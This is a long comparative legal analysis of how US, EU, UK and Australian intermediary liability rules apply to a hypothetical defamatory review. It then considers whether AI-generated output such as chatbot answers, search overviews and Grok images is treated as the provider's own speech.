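# How Differences in Intermediary Liability Law Affect Where and How AI Is Deployed

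## Liability shields for hosted content in the US, EU, UK and Australia

Intermediary liability law determines when an online service is liable for content that someone else put on it. Legislators wrote most of the original rules between 1996 and 2002, when web hosts and message boards faced lawsuits over posts that no employee had read. The United States protected services with almost no conditions, while the European Union adopted a shield that a service loses if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. The UK adopted the EU rule and later added its own defences. Australia largely left the matter to judges until the 2020s.

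AI companies face the same differences in law. A chatbot or image generator usually serves many countries from the same few models, and it is often part of a search engine or social network that these rules already cover. A company could base itself where the law is mildest, withhold a product from countries where the legal risk is high, or build one product strict enough for every country. How strongly the law encourages any of these choices depends on how much the four systems differ.

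### Hosts, publishers and kinds of shield

An intermediary is a service that carries, stores or finds content made by others, such as an internet access company, a cloud store, a search engine or a social network. A host is an intermediary that stores content at a user's request. EU law has a narrower class, the online platform, for hosts that also spread what they store to the public. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives social networks and online marketplaces as examples, and treats an online newspaper's comments section as a feature that may fall outside the class.

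The Queensland Law Handbook, a guide to the law of that Australian state, defines a publisher in defamation law as anyone who communicates defamatory matter to a third party. Under that definition, a host can be the publisher of words it has never seen. A liability shield is any legal rule that stops or limits the resulting claims.

Liability shields differ in what a service must do to keep them. Under an immunity, in the loose sense most people use, the service is not liable for other people's content, whatever it knew and however slowly it reacted. A conditional safe harbour protects the service until it learns of illegal content and fails to act. Under a defence, the service is liable unless it proves certain facts, for instance that it ran a complaints channel and acted in time. It must also pay lawyers for long enough to prove those facts.

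These rules all concern claims, usually for damages, by people whom the content has harmed. Safety duties are separate obligations to assess and reduce risks to users, whether or not anyone sues. A regulator enforces them, and it can fine a service that has a complete defence to a damages claim.

An AI service may involve several companies, each with a different relation to the content. The model developer trains the model. A deployer builds that model into its own product, such as a restaurant booking assistant, and users see the deployer as the provider. A social network that runs a built-in bot that posts among human users, as X does with Grok, is both host and AI provider. Sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download models that other people have uploaded, look most like traditional hosts. It is separately disputed whether any of the shields covers text that a model composes,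 as opposed to text it finds and shows unchanged.

One hypothetical dispute is enough to compare the four systems. A customer posts a review on a restaurant site falsely stating that the owner of a named café steals from customers' coats. The owner writes to the site, identifies the review and explains why it is untrue. The site leaves it up for three weeks and then deletes it. The reviewer used a made-up name, so the owner would much rather sue the site. The reviewer is liable for the false statement in all four systems, but they differ on whether the site is liable too.

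### United States

The American rule is the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, known as Section 230. Congress enacted it in 1996, after courts had held services that removed some offensive posts liable for the ones they missed, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Subsection (c)(1) provides that no interactive computer service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that another content provider supplied. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

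Judges apply this as a three-part test, which the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) restated in November. The defendant is protected if it runs an interactive computer service, the claim seeks to treat it as publisher or speaker, and the information comes from someone else. The café owner's claim meets all three conditions, so it fails. The letter and the three weeks make no difference, because another federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service keeps its protection after it learns of a defamatory post, and later courts followed it.

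In the US, a business owner may not even be able to force a website to delete a hostile review. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment against a former client over hostile Yelp reviews, along with an order that Yelp remove them. The California Supreme Court ruled that the order could not bind Yelp. US law differs from EU, UK and Australian law more sharply on removal than on damages.

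Under subsection (c)(2), the site is not liable to the reviewer for deleting the review if it considers the review objectionable and acts in good faith. The subsection also protects companies that supply filtering tools.

Section 230 does not shield platforms from federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. State law applies only to the extent that it is consistent with the section. Courts read the exceptions narrowly. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe* sued Meta under the federal trafficking statute, arguing that Instagram had failed to ban traffickers and that its recommendation algorithms had connected them with vulnerable people. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the trafficking claim on both theories, though it reversed another part of the dismissal and sent the case back. In an earlier case against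 Reddit, the same court had limited the trafficking exception to websites whose own conduct violates the criminal statute.

A site loses the protection for content it writes itself. If the review site ran its own headline calling the owner a thief, it would be a content provider for that headline and could be held liable for it like anyone else. Most American litigation now concerns the many cases between the untouched review and the site's own headline, which involve rankings, prompts, questionnaires and design features.

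Thousands of lawsuits in a federal court in California allege that Facebook, Instagram and other platforms encourage addictive use by teenagers and fail to protect them. Meta asked the trial judge to dismiss many of the claims under Section 230, but the judge dismissed only some. Meta appealed at once, and on 10 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not confer immunity from suit.

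The distinction between immunity from suit and a defence to liability comes from the rules on appeals. A litigant in a US federal court can normally appeal only once, after final judgment. The collateral order doctrine is a narrow exception that allows an immediate appeal from a ruling that conclusively settles a question separate from the merits and could not be effectively reviewed later. A ruling denying immunity from suit meets the last condition because immunity is a right not to stand trial, which is lost once the trial takes place. A ruling rejecting a defence to liability does not, because an appeal court can still find for the defendant after judgment.

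Meta pointed to words in Section 230 providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The panel read them as a rule about which law prevails when state and federal law conflict, and attributed their overlap with the next phrase, on liability, to cautious drafting. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the panel that Congress knows how to grant immunity from suit when it wants to, citing a statute on charitable gifts that expressly frees defendants from the cost and burden of discovery and trial. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have squarely decided the point, had reached the same result in 2016. The panel added that Meta's appeal also failed the other two conditions, because the trial judge had said the question might be reopened and the Section 230 question could not be separated from the facts of each claim.

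The ruling matters outside the courts because most of the money in an American lawsuit goes on what follows a failed motion to dismiss, above all discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and produce witnesses. Suppose the motion costs *m*, an appeal costs *a*, discovery and trial together cost *d*, and the trial judge wrongly refuses to dismiss with probability *q*. A service that can appeal at once expects to spend *m* + *qa* to get rid of a bad claim. One that has to wait until after trial expects to spend *m* + *q*(*d* + *a*). The ruling therefore raises the expected cost by *qd*. A rational service would pay up to about that much more to settle, or would avoid the expense by deleting the café review when it receives the owner's letter.

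Critics think this ruling removes the most important part of the law. Mike Masnick's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), published in Techdirt, argues that the shield's whole practical value is early dismissal, and recalls an older Ninth Circuit opinion that warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the ruling will most hurt services without Meta's money, which will take down lawful speech to avoid the expense. The privacy group EPIC explains the opposing reasoning, which is that if parties could appeal every ruling immediately, they could prolong cases indefinitely and make them more expensive for everyone.

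The critics are right about the direction of the effect but overstate its size. The ruling changes nothing when the trial judge grants the motion to dismiss. That happened to the trafficking claim in *Jane Doe*, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal less than three months after the *California* decision. A trial judge may still certify a hard question for early appeal, though the judge declined Meta's request to do so on one set of claims. No Ninth Circuit decision had ever established the right that Meta lost. The ruling adds cost in close cases, where *q* is large. *q* is close to zero for an ordinary review site sued over an ordinary review, but it may be higher for a company whose product mixes other people's words with its own. Many of those companies have their headquarters in California, which the Ninth Circuit covers.

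### European Union

EU law sets out exemptions from liability for illegal content but, as the legal scholar Busch (2023) explains, gives no positive basis for holding a service liable. The national law of each member state determines whether the service would be liable without an exemption. A café owner suing over illegal content would rely on French law in Lyon and German law in Munich, and the EU exemptions would limit both claims.

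The EU's liability exemptions first appeared in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and moved into the Digital Services Act in 2022. Article 4 covers mere conduits, such as internet access companies, Article 5 covers caching, the temporary copying that speeds up transmission, and Article 6 covers hosts. A host is not liable for what a user stores if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content and, where the claim is for damages, no awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access. The host loses the exemption if the user was acting under its authority or control. Van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host* reports that lawyers generally read the exemption as unchanged from the directive, even though hosts now run elaborate moderation systems and play a much larger role in public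 life.

Article 8, which Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces, forbids any general obligation to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity. So the review site need not read reviews before they appear, and it is protected from liability until the owner's letter arrives.

Under Article 16 of the same Act, a notice gives a host actual knowledge if a diligent host could see the illegality from it without detailed legal examination. A letter with proof that the café was closed that day would probably meet this test, but one that only says "this is a lie" about a theft nobody else witnessed may well not. National courts settle details the Act leaves open. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a 2016 case about a site for rating doctors, required the site to put a specific complaint to the reviewer and ask for evidence that the treatment had taken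 place. If the café owner's letter met the Article 16 test, the site has lost its exemption by staying silent for three weeks, and national defamation law determines whether it is liable.

The shield in Article 6 still leaves courts and authorities free to order a host to end or prevent an infringement, including by taking content down. In 2019, in an Austrian politician's case against Facebook, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that EU law does not stop a national court from making such an order apply worldwide. A company also cannot escape the EU's rules just by moving its headquarters, because they cover any service with a substantial connection to the Union, such as a significant number of users there or advertising aimed at them. Being accessible from the Union is not enough to establish that connection.

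In December 2025 the CJEU's *Russmedia* judgment created an exception to this scheme. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, without her consent. The company removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The first court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court found for the company because it was merely a host, and a higher Romanian court then asked the CJEU for guidance.

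A host can hardly act more expeditiously than within an hour, so the woman would have lost if Article 6 or its predecessor had governed the case. But she also relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which puts duties on any "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator of the marketplace is a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person they describe or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse to publish unless another GDPR exception applies. It must also take technical measures against copying, and it cannot rely on the liability exemptions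 to avoid any of these duties.

In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the CJEU considered whether the e-Commerce Directive's liability exemptions apply to data protection claims. The directive excludes data protection questions from its scope, but the GDPR states that it is "without prejudice" to those exemptions. The Court gave priority to the directive's exclusion. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, describes the outcome as joint controllership, in which the site and the user share responsibility for the same unlawful post.

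Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches beyond one Romanian marketplace. Woods (2025) reports that some think it reshapes the duties of online operators, while others doubt that its points generalise. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) extends the judgment's reasoning to Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the Digital Services Act, and to all personal data in user content over which a platform exerts enough control. A commentary on LexBlog favours a narrower reading, noting that the Court relied on Russmedia's terms of use, which gave the company wide freedom to exploit users' advertisements for its own purposes. The narrower reading seems to understate the judgment's reach. Many sites claim broad rights over what users post, and the Court's main reason for calling Russmedia a controller, that an advertisement reaches the internet only because the marketplace publishes it, fits almost any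 platform.

An accusation of theft is personal data, so the café owner can argue that the review site is a joint controller and demand erasure and perhaps compensation, and the site could not use the hosting shield against those demands. The duty to check content before publication does not clearly extend to the accusation, because the Court attached that duty to sensitive data, which includes health, sex life, religion and political opinions, while the GDPR deals with criminal offences in a separate article. If the reviewer had written that the owner had a particular disease, the site might have been in breach as soon as the review appeared.

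### United Kingdom

Britain implemented the e-Commerce Directive through the Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002 and kept them after leaving the EU. Regulation 19 covers hosting and applies the same test of knowledge, awareness and expeditious removal. It protects a host from damages and criminal penalties but not from injunctions. The Regulations do not include the Directive's ban on general monitoring, which bound Britain as a member state but no longer restrains Parliament. *Russmedia* does not bind British courts, though they may take account of it, and the UK GDPR is still similar enough to the EU's for claimants to try the same argument.

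A host can know that a statement is defamatory and still be protected. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006) the High Court in London reasoned that a host cannot know that a statement is unlawful without some idea of whether its author has a defence, such as truth. The host would therefore keep its protection under regulation 19 if the café owner complained without supporting evidence, but would probably lose it if the owner provided some.

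The Defamation Act 2013 added further rules for England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate statutes. A claimant must first show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. An accusation of theft against a shopkeeper might meet this test. Section 5 gives website operators a defence if they prove that they did not post the statement. The claimant can defeat this defence by showing that they could not identify the poster well enough to sue, that they gave the operator a notice of complaint, and that the operator failed to respond as the accompanying regulations require.

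Those regulations give the operator 48 hours to forward the complaint to the reviewer, who has five days to answer. If the reviewer does not answer, the operator must take the review down within a further 48 hours. If the operator has no way to contact the reviewer, it must take the review down within 48 hours of the complaint. Weekends and public holidays do not count towards the 48-hour periods. If the reviewer stands by the review and supplies a real name and address, the operator may leave it up and keep the defence. An operator can moderate posts without losing the defence, but loses it if it acts with malice.

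Section 10 applies at an earlier stage of the case. A court has no jurisdiction over a defamation claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of the statement, unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue the author, editor or publisher. "Publisher" here means a commercial publisher, a much narrower class than under the Queensland definition, so section 10 will normally protect a review site.

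Under English law, the result depends on whether the reviewer can be identified. The reviewer in this example used a false name, so section 10 does not bar the claim, and three weeks is well beyond the section 5 timetable, which leaves the site exposed to liability. Had the reviewer posted under a real name with a traceable address, the owner would have had to sue the reviewer, and the site could have left the accusation up indefinitely. Parliament wanted to steer claimants towards the author, and gave hosts a reason to know who their users are.

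### Australia

Australian law starts from the harshest position of the four. In *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller* (2021), Dylan Voller sued three media companies over comments that the public had left about him on the companies' Facebook pages. Australia's highest court, the High Court, held that the companies were publishers of the comments. As the Queensland Law Handbook summarises it, the companies had facilitated, encouraged and so assisted the posting, and it did not matter whether they knew of the comments or meant to publish them. That reasoning fits a review site, which invites strangers to comment on cafés, at least as well as it fits a newspaper's Facebook page. Under the common law alone, the site is the publisher of our review from the moment it is posted.

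*Google LLC v Defteros* (2022) limited who counts as a publisher in Australian defamation law. A Melbourne solicitor sued Google because a search for the solicitor's name returned a link to a newspaper article about criminal charges that prosecutors had since withdrawn. Mallesons' *Only the link*, a law firm's note on the decision, describes a five-to-two split in the High Court. The majority held that a hyperlink is a tool for reaching another page and that Google had taken no part in writing or spreading the article. Two judges stressed that the user's decision to click was a vital step in which Google played no role. The dissenters thought that a company that designs, ranks and profits from search results is not a passive instrument. Justice Gageler, in the majority, treated paid links separately, as advertisements, and left open the possibility that a link combined with other factors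 could amount to publication. Because Google was protected for merely linking to the article, a service that repeats a page's content cannot count on the same protection.

The states and territories, which make Australian defamation law on a common model, then legislated. The package as enacted in the Northern Territory's *Defamation Legislation Amendment Act 2025* has two exemptions and one defence, which work quite differently.

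The first exemption covers caching, conduit and storage services. It applies whether or not the service knew that the matter was defamatory, which makes it closer to Section 230 than to any European shield. But the service must prove that its role was limited to those functions and that it did not start the publication, choose the recipients, encourage the poster, or edit or promote the matter. The second exemption covers search engines for automated results, also regardless of knowledge, unless someone paid for the result to appear or rank higher. For this purpose, a search result means only a page's title, link, extract or image.

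A review site's principal function is to publish opinions, and storing them is incidental, so it has to use the defence for "digital intermediaries". These are people or companies, other than the author, originator or poster, who provide or administer the online service. Running a page on someone else's social network is enough, so the media companies in *Voller* would now qualify. The defendant must prove that it had an accessible complaints mechanism when the matter was published and, if the plaintiff complained in writing, that reasonable steps to prevent access were taken within seven days. The defence fails if the defendant was malicious in providing the service, but moderating content does not defeat it.

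The site in the example missed the seven-day deadline by two weeks and has no defence. The owner's complaint need only give a name, identify the review and where it is, and state that the owner considers it defamatory, without proving that it is false. In the EU, a host can argue that a complaint with so little detail gave it no knowledge of anything illegal, and an English host can make a similar argument. An Australian host that wants certainty will delete the review on request. Before suing, the owner must still send a formal "concerns notice", generally wait 28 days, and be ready to prove serious harm to reputation.

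The Act also addresses the question that divided the commentators on the Ninth Circuit. A judge must normally decide whether an exemption applies as soon as practicable before trial, and may dismiss the case at that point. This rule covers only the exemptions, so a review site using the complaints defence must rely on the court's ordinary powers to end a case early, and may have to go to trial to prove that it acted in time. A court that has given judgment against the reviewer can order the site to block the review even if the site was never a party and is not liable, the opposite of the outcome in Yelp's California case.

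New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory brought the intermediary provisions into force in July 2024, and Victoria did so that September. Queensland and the Northern Territory passed theirs in 2025, while Western Australia and South Australia were slower to adopt them. Where the provisions do not apply, a host must rely on the older defence of innocent dissemination, which is open only to a secondary distributor that neither knew nor ought to have known that the matter was defamatory.

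The table sets out the café dispute under each system, leaving aside the data protection claim that *Russmedia* makes possible in the EU.

| | Who is liable for the false review | From when the site is liable | What ends the site's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The reviewer alone | Never, even after a complaint | Helping to create the content, or a claim within a listed exception |
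| European Union | The reviewer, and the site if it knows and delays | Once it has knowledge or awareness and fails to act expeditiously | A sufficiently clear notice followed by delay, or control over the reviewer |
| England and Wales | The reviewer, and the site if the owner cannot practicably sue the reviewer | After an adequate complaint about an unidentifiable reviewer, if the site also misses the timetable and has lost the hosting shield | Missed steps under section 5 together with knowledge and delay under the 2002 Regulations |
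| Australia, with the reforms | The reviewer, and the site as publisher unless it proves the defence | Seven days after a written complaint, or from posting if it had no complaints channel | Missing the deadline, lacking a complaints channel, or malice |
| Australia, without them | The reviewer, and the site as publisher unless it proves innocent dissemination | When it knew or ought to have known that the review was defamatory | Actual knowledge or negligence |

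## Whether AI output counts as the provider's own speech

In the café dispute, a customer wrote the review. If a chatbot had written the accusation instead, the owner would have no reviewer to sue, and the company that runs the chatbot would have no obvious third party to blame. Whether the company would still be protected from liability depends on how the law classifies text or images that a model generates.

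The argument against shielding AI providers is that liability shields cover only content that comes from someone other than the service, and a generative model composes statements that nobody else has made. If both premises are true, the provider is the source of those statements and is legally responsible for them like any other author.

The wording of all four bodies of law supports the premise about outside content. Section 230 applies to information from "another" content provider, the EU and UK hosting rules apply to information that a user supplies, and the Australian complaints defence excludes the author, originator or poster of the matter. The premise about composition describes how a product works, so it may hold for some products but not others. The conclusion also requires, though this often goes unstated, that the provider made the statement, rather than the user who typed the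 prompt or the people who wrote the training text.

### One accusation in six products

Suppose the review site adds an AI assistant that answers a question about the café by displaying the customer's review word for word. The model chose the review but wrote none of it, so the site's legal position is unchanged.

If the assistant instead condenses forty reviews into "some customers report thefts from coats", and only one customer wrote that, the model has added the plural. Even a faithful summary is risky, because in defamation law a person who repeats an accusation is generally liable as if they had made it. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists summaries of user reviews among the outputs that courts may treat as new content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling on a similar product, the files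 on individuals that the data company LiveRamp offered for sale. The court held that LiveRamp was a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the files.

A search engine's AI answer draws on several pages. If it combines a theft from a page about one café with the name from a page about another, it makes an accusation that appears on neither page. A chatbot that answers from the model alone has no source pages. Apart from the provider, the only possible authors are the people whose writing was in the training data, and they may never have mentioned the café.

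A bot that posts in public threads, such as Grok on X, also composes its replies, but for a larger audience. The company hosts the user's question and generates the reply, so liability protection can cover one post in a thread but not another. The assumption that generating content makes it the company's own speech is weakest here, since a user who asks the bot for a sexual image of a real person has decided what the image will show.

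A repository of downloadable models stores files of numbers that other people uploaded. These models produce no output until someone runs them, so the repository is a host in the ordinary sense, and any liability for the output is more likely to fall on whoever runs the model. In the EU, a complaint would seldom end the repository's protection, because a host can hardly tell from it that a general-purpose model file is illegal. A model that someone has tuned to produce sexual images of a named person would be easier to judge.

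### Material contribution in American courts

Section 230 treats anyone even partly responsible for content as an information content provider. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same text, and a service that helped write it is not protected just because a user also helped. Read literally, the definition would leave no website immune for its users' posts, since every website contributes something to them, if only the layout.

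Courts avoid that result with the material contribution test, under which a service develops content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the leading case, from 2008, the flat-sharing site Roommates.com had required users to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children that allegedly broke housing law. The dating site in an earlier case, *Carafano*, had also used a questionnaire, but a prankster had supplied the false answers about an actress, and the site kept its protection.

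*Forrest v. Meta* (2024) applied the test to generative AI. A prominent businessman sued over advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta "drives and ultimately determines" what the finished advertisements look like and offers AI tools that optimise them, according to the ruling as excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judge found a factual dispute about Meta's role that could not be resolved at the outset.

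*Bouck v. Meta* went further in March 2026. The plaintiffs lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and sell their own holdings as the price rises. They alleged the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into new text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the claims without the scammers' input, but held that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta". On that view, a prompt does not make the user the sole author. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented and point out that the judge could have relied on material contribution alone.

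On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs had complained that Meta's algorithms amplified the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 covers amplifying other people's words. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of *Bouck* in which Section 230 covers text a model reproduces verbatim but not text it newly composes.

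Seeborg nevertheless dismissed *Bouck* in June. A 1998 statute bars most state-law class actions about false statements in the sale of securities, and the plaintiffs had brought their case within it by arguing that Meta helped write the advertisements. Another judge followed that ruling in two similar cases in July. The March decision therefore remains one trial judge's response to allegations, and nobody has had to prove what the tool generated.

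A platform does not lose its liability protection merely by using AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal district court found that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, which involves other people's words and adds none of X's own.

Courts disagree about whether recommending content, which lies between moderating and composing it, is the platform's own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's algorithmic recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, because the personalised feed was TikTok's own expression. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm bulletin, the court warned that the approach would expose platforms to effectively unlimited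 liability for third-party content. If *Anderson* is right, AI-generated output easily counts as the provider's own speech, since TikTok had not even made the video it recommended. *Patterson* leaves open whether generated output is the provider's speech.

### Arguments over extending Section 230

The best textual argument for a shield is that Section 230 defines protected services to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that can reorganise or translate it. A summary is a digest, so Congress arguably expected protected services to produce summaries. Opponents can answer that the definition determines which companies are eligible but does not make a digest somebody else's information. That answer is convincing for any sentence that adds to its source. It is less convincing for a faithful summary, because Congress would then have listed digesting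 as a function of protected services but left the resulting digests unprotected.

Another argument for Section 230 immunity is that a chatbot is neutral because it applies the same process to every prompt. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts have extended Section 230 as far as possible and will continue to do so, and noted that some have excused companies whose algorithms are "content neutral". The argument works well when a user asks for a paragraph calling a café owner a thief, since the user supplied the accusation, but badly when the user asks only whether the café's coffee is good and the model produces the accusation unprompted.

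Supporters of immunity for AI output can also argue that the 1996 law was meant to let services grow without having to vet everything that passed through them. But a person harmed by a hosted post can still sue whoever wrote it, while a person harmed by generated output would often have no one to sue if the provider were immune.

On the other side, a commentary in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that Section 230 should not protect a provider when its chatbot produces false information that did not previously exist in any form. To the argument that models merely rearrange other people's words, it borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people do the same whenever they speak, and nobody excuses their defamatory sentences on that ground. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not cover chatbots, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect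 AI*. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI now generates content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", as quoted by GZERO Media. Gorsuch was using the terms of the statute's definition, but a remark from the bench has no legal force.

Providers have not always invoked Section 230 to defend AI output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia radio host sued after ChatGPT, answering a journalist's questions about a lawsuit, falsely linked the host to embezzlement. OpenAI won on other grounds. Quinn Emanuel reports that the court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious. American defamation law generally requires a plaintiff to prove fault, so a careful provider can win without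 immunity. Other plaintiffs have based their claims on product design, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a chatbot's effect on a child.

The question therefore remains open at the appellate level. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, noted in January that US courts had yet to decide whether a generative model is a creator or a host, and in August Crowell & Moring still described this as an issue of first impression. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) summarises an article by two lawyers that finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230's protection at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

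Litigation over Grok may force courts to decide whether AI output is the provider's own speech. The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, which makes Grok, in January 2026 over sexually explicit images of her. Her lawyers' announcement, C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026), attributes both the creation and the dissemination of the images to Grok, which treats xAI as their author as well as their host. Four people have brought a proposed class action in San José on similar facts, but the parties have been arguing over whether to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

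This uncertainty is expensive for providers based in California. Under the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, a provider that is denied Section 230 protection must usually wait until the end of the case to appeal, and nobody can yet say which denials are wrong when the case involves AI output.

### Proposals in Washington

Politicians have proposed both increasing and reducing AI companies' liability. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate, but it stalled when Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Fortune. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would protect AI developers from liability when other people misuse their models. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would repeal Section 230, which courts still apply.

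The two 2026 proposals would change less for generated falsehoods than they appear to. The White House proposal would protect providers against users' misuse, but asking a chatbot whether a café is any good is not misuse, so the proposal would not help a provider whose model invented a theft in its answer. It would matter more for Grok's images, which users requested, and for developers whose downloadable models other people run. Section 230 may never have protected chatbots, and removing it would mainly affect hosts.

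### The Munich and Berlin rulings

The fullest judicial reasoning on generated output comes from Germany. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May by a Munich regional court, two related publishing companies sought an injunction against Google. When someone typed the name of the companies' online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Above the links, Google then showed an AI Overview, its machine-written summary, which began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps and invoices after phone calls that never took place, and advised readers not to pay.

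The overview confused the publishers with unrelated firms. Its leading source was a law firm's article that did not mention them. The publishers' lawyer complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to the address the lawyer had used, so the lawyer resubmitted the complaint through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

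Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German courts treat a search operator as an "indirect interferer", which must act only once it learns of an obvious violation. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, justified this rule by saying that people could not use the internet without search engines and that an operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. Google also argued that there was no obvious violation in the complaint, that some real customers had criticised the publishers online, and that users know they should check the links.

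The court held Google directly liable for three reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it, and, most importantly, the overview contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also saw a gap in legal protection. The publishers could not sue the operators of those pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims would have no remedy against a falsehood that took some investigation to expose.

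The reasons for limiting search engines' liability did not apply to AI overviews. Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can search the web without overviews. Users' ability to check the links did not excuse a false overview either, because newspapers are liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and the court applied the same principle to a self-contained answer.

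Google therefore could not rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. The court barred it from repeating most of the accusations, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court refused to limit the injunction to Germany because other EU states recognise such decisions. The court rejected two of the publishers' allegations, including one about working with a debt collector.

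The judges acknowledged that a provider's duty to check its output might arise only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. That limit could soften the result if higher courts adopt it, because the provider of an AI answer would then have about as much time to react as a host, though it would also have to investigate violations that are not obvious. The case concerned an injunction, which Article 6 permits even against a protected host. Losing the protection from liability matters most when a claimant wants damages, which the publishers did not seek in these proceedings.

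The judgment treats the provider as a speaker for liability but gives it less freedom of expression than a speaker usually has. The judges gave less weight to Google's interest in free expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. *Anderson* supports a different approach in the United States, where a company loses Section 230 protection if a feed or an answer is its own expression, but can try to claim First Amendment protection.

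Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google told the German broadcaster DW it invests heavily in the quality of its overviews, and that it announced an appeal in June. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), part of a perfume group sued Google under trade mark and competition law because its AI answers listed and linked to sellers of cheap imitations when users asked for "scent twins" of the group's brands.

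A company infringes an EU trade mark only if it controls the use of the mark and uses it in its own commercial communication. The judges found that Google met neither condition. In their view, an attentive user recognises the AI answer as a "new search result format" that condenses other people's pages, and Google has no decisive influence over its content. The competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor do not compete.

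The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two rulings do not necessarily conflict, since both ask whether the output looks like a search result or like an independent statement. The outcomes are compatible, because the perfume answers in the Berlin case largely matched what the linked sites offered, while the Munich overview contained made-up claims. But the courts do conflict on the facts about Google's role, since Munich held that Google alone influences the algorithms and Berlin held that it does not steer the content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* considers the Berlin view shaky because the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers appear.

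The Munich and Berlin courts would probably agree about an accusation that the AI invented. They might well disagree about an accurate summary of a false review. The Munich court's point about wording and structure could make the summary the provider's own speech, while the Berlin court's reasoning would treat it as a search result. American courts have the same difficulty with summaries.

Other German decisions lean towards liability. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability in principle under competition law, although the claimant lost because the AI overview was not false. Vetrugno also cites a Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm that allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. These cases rest on different statutes, and courts in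 other member states need not follow any of them. The EU will not have a single answer unless the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets Article 6.

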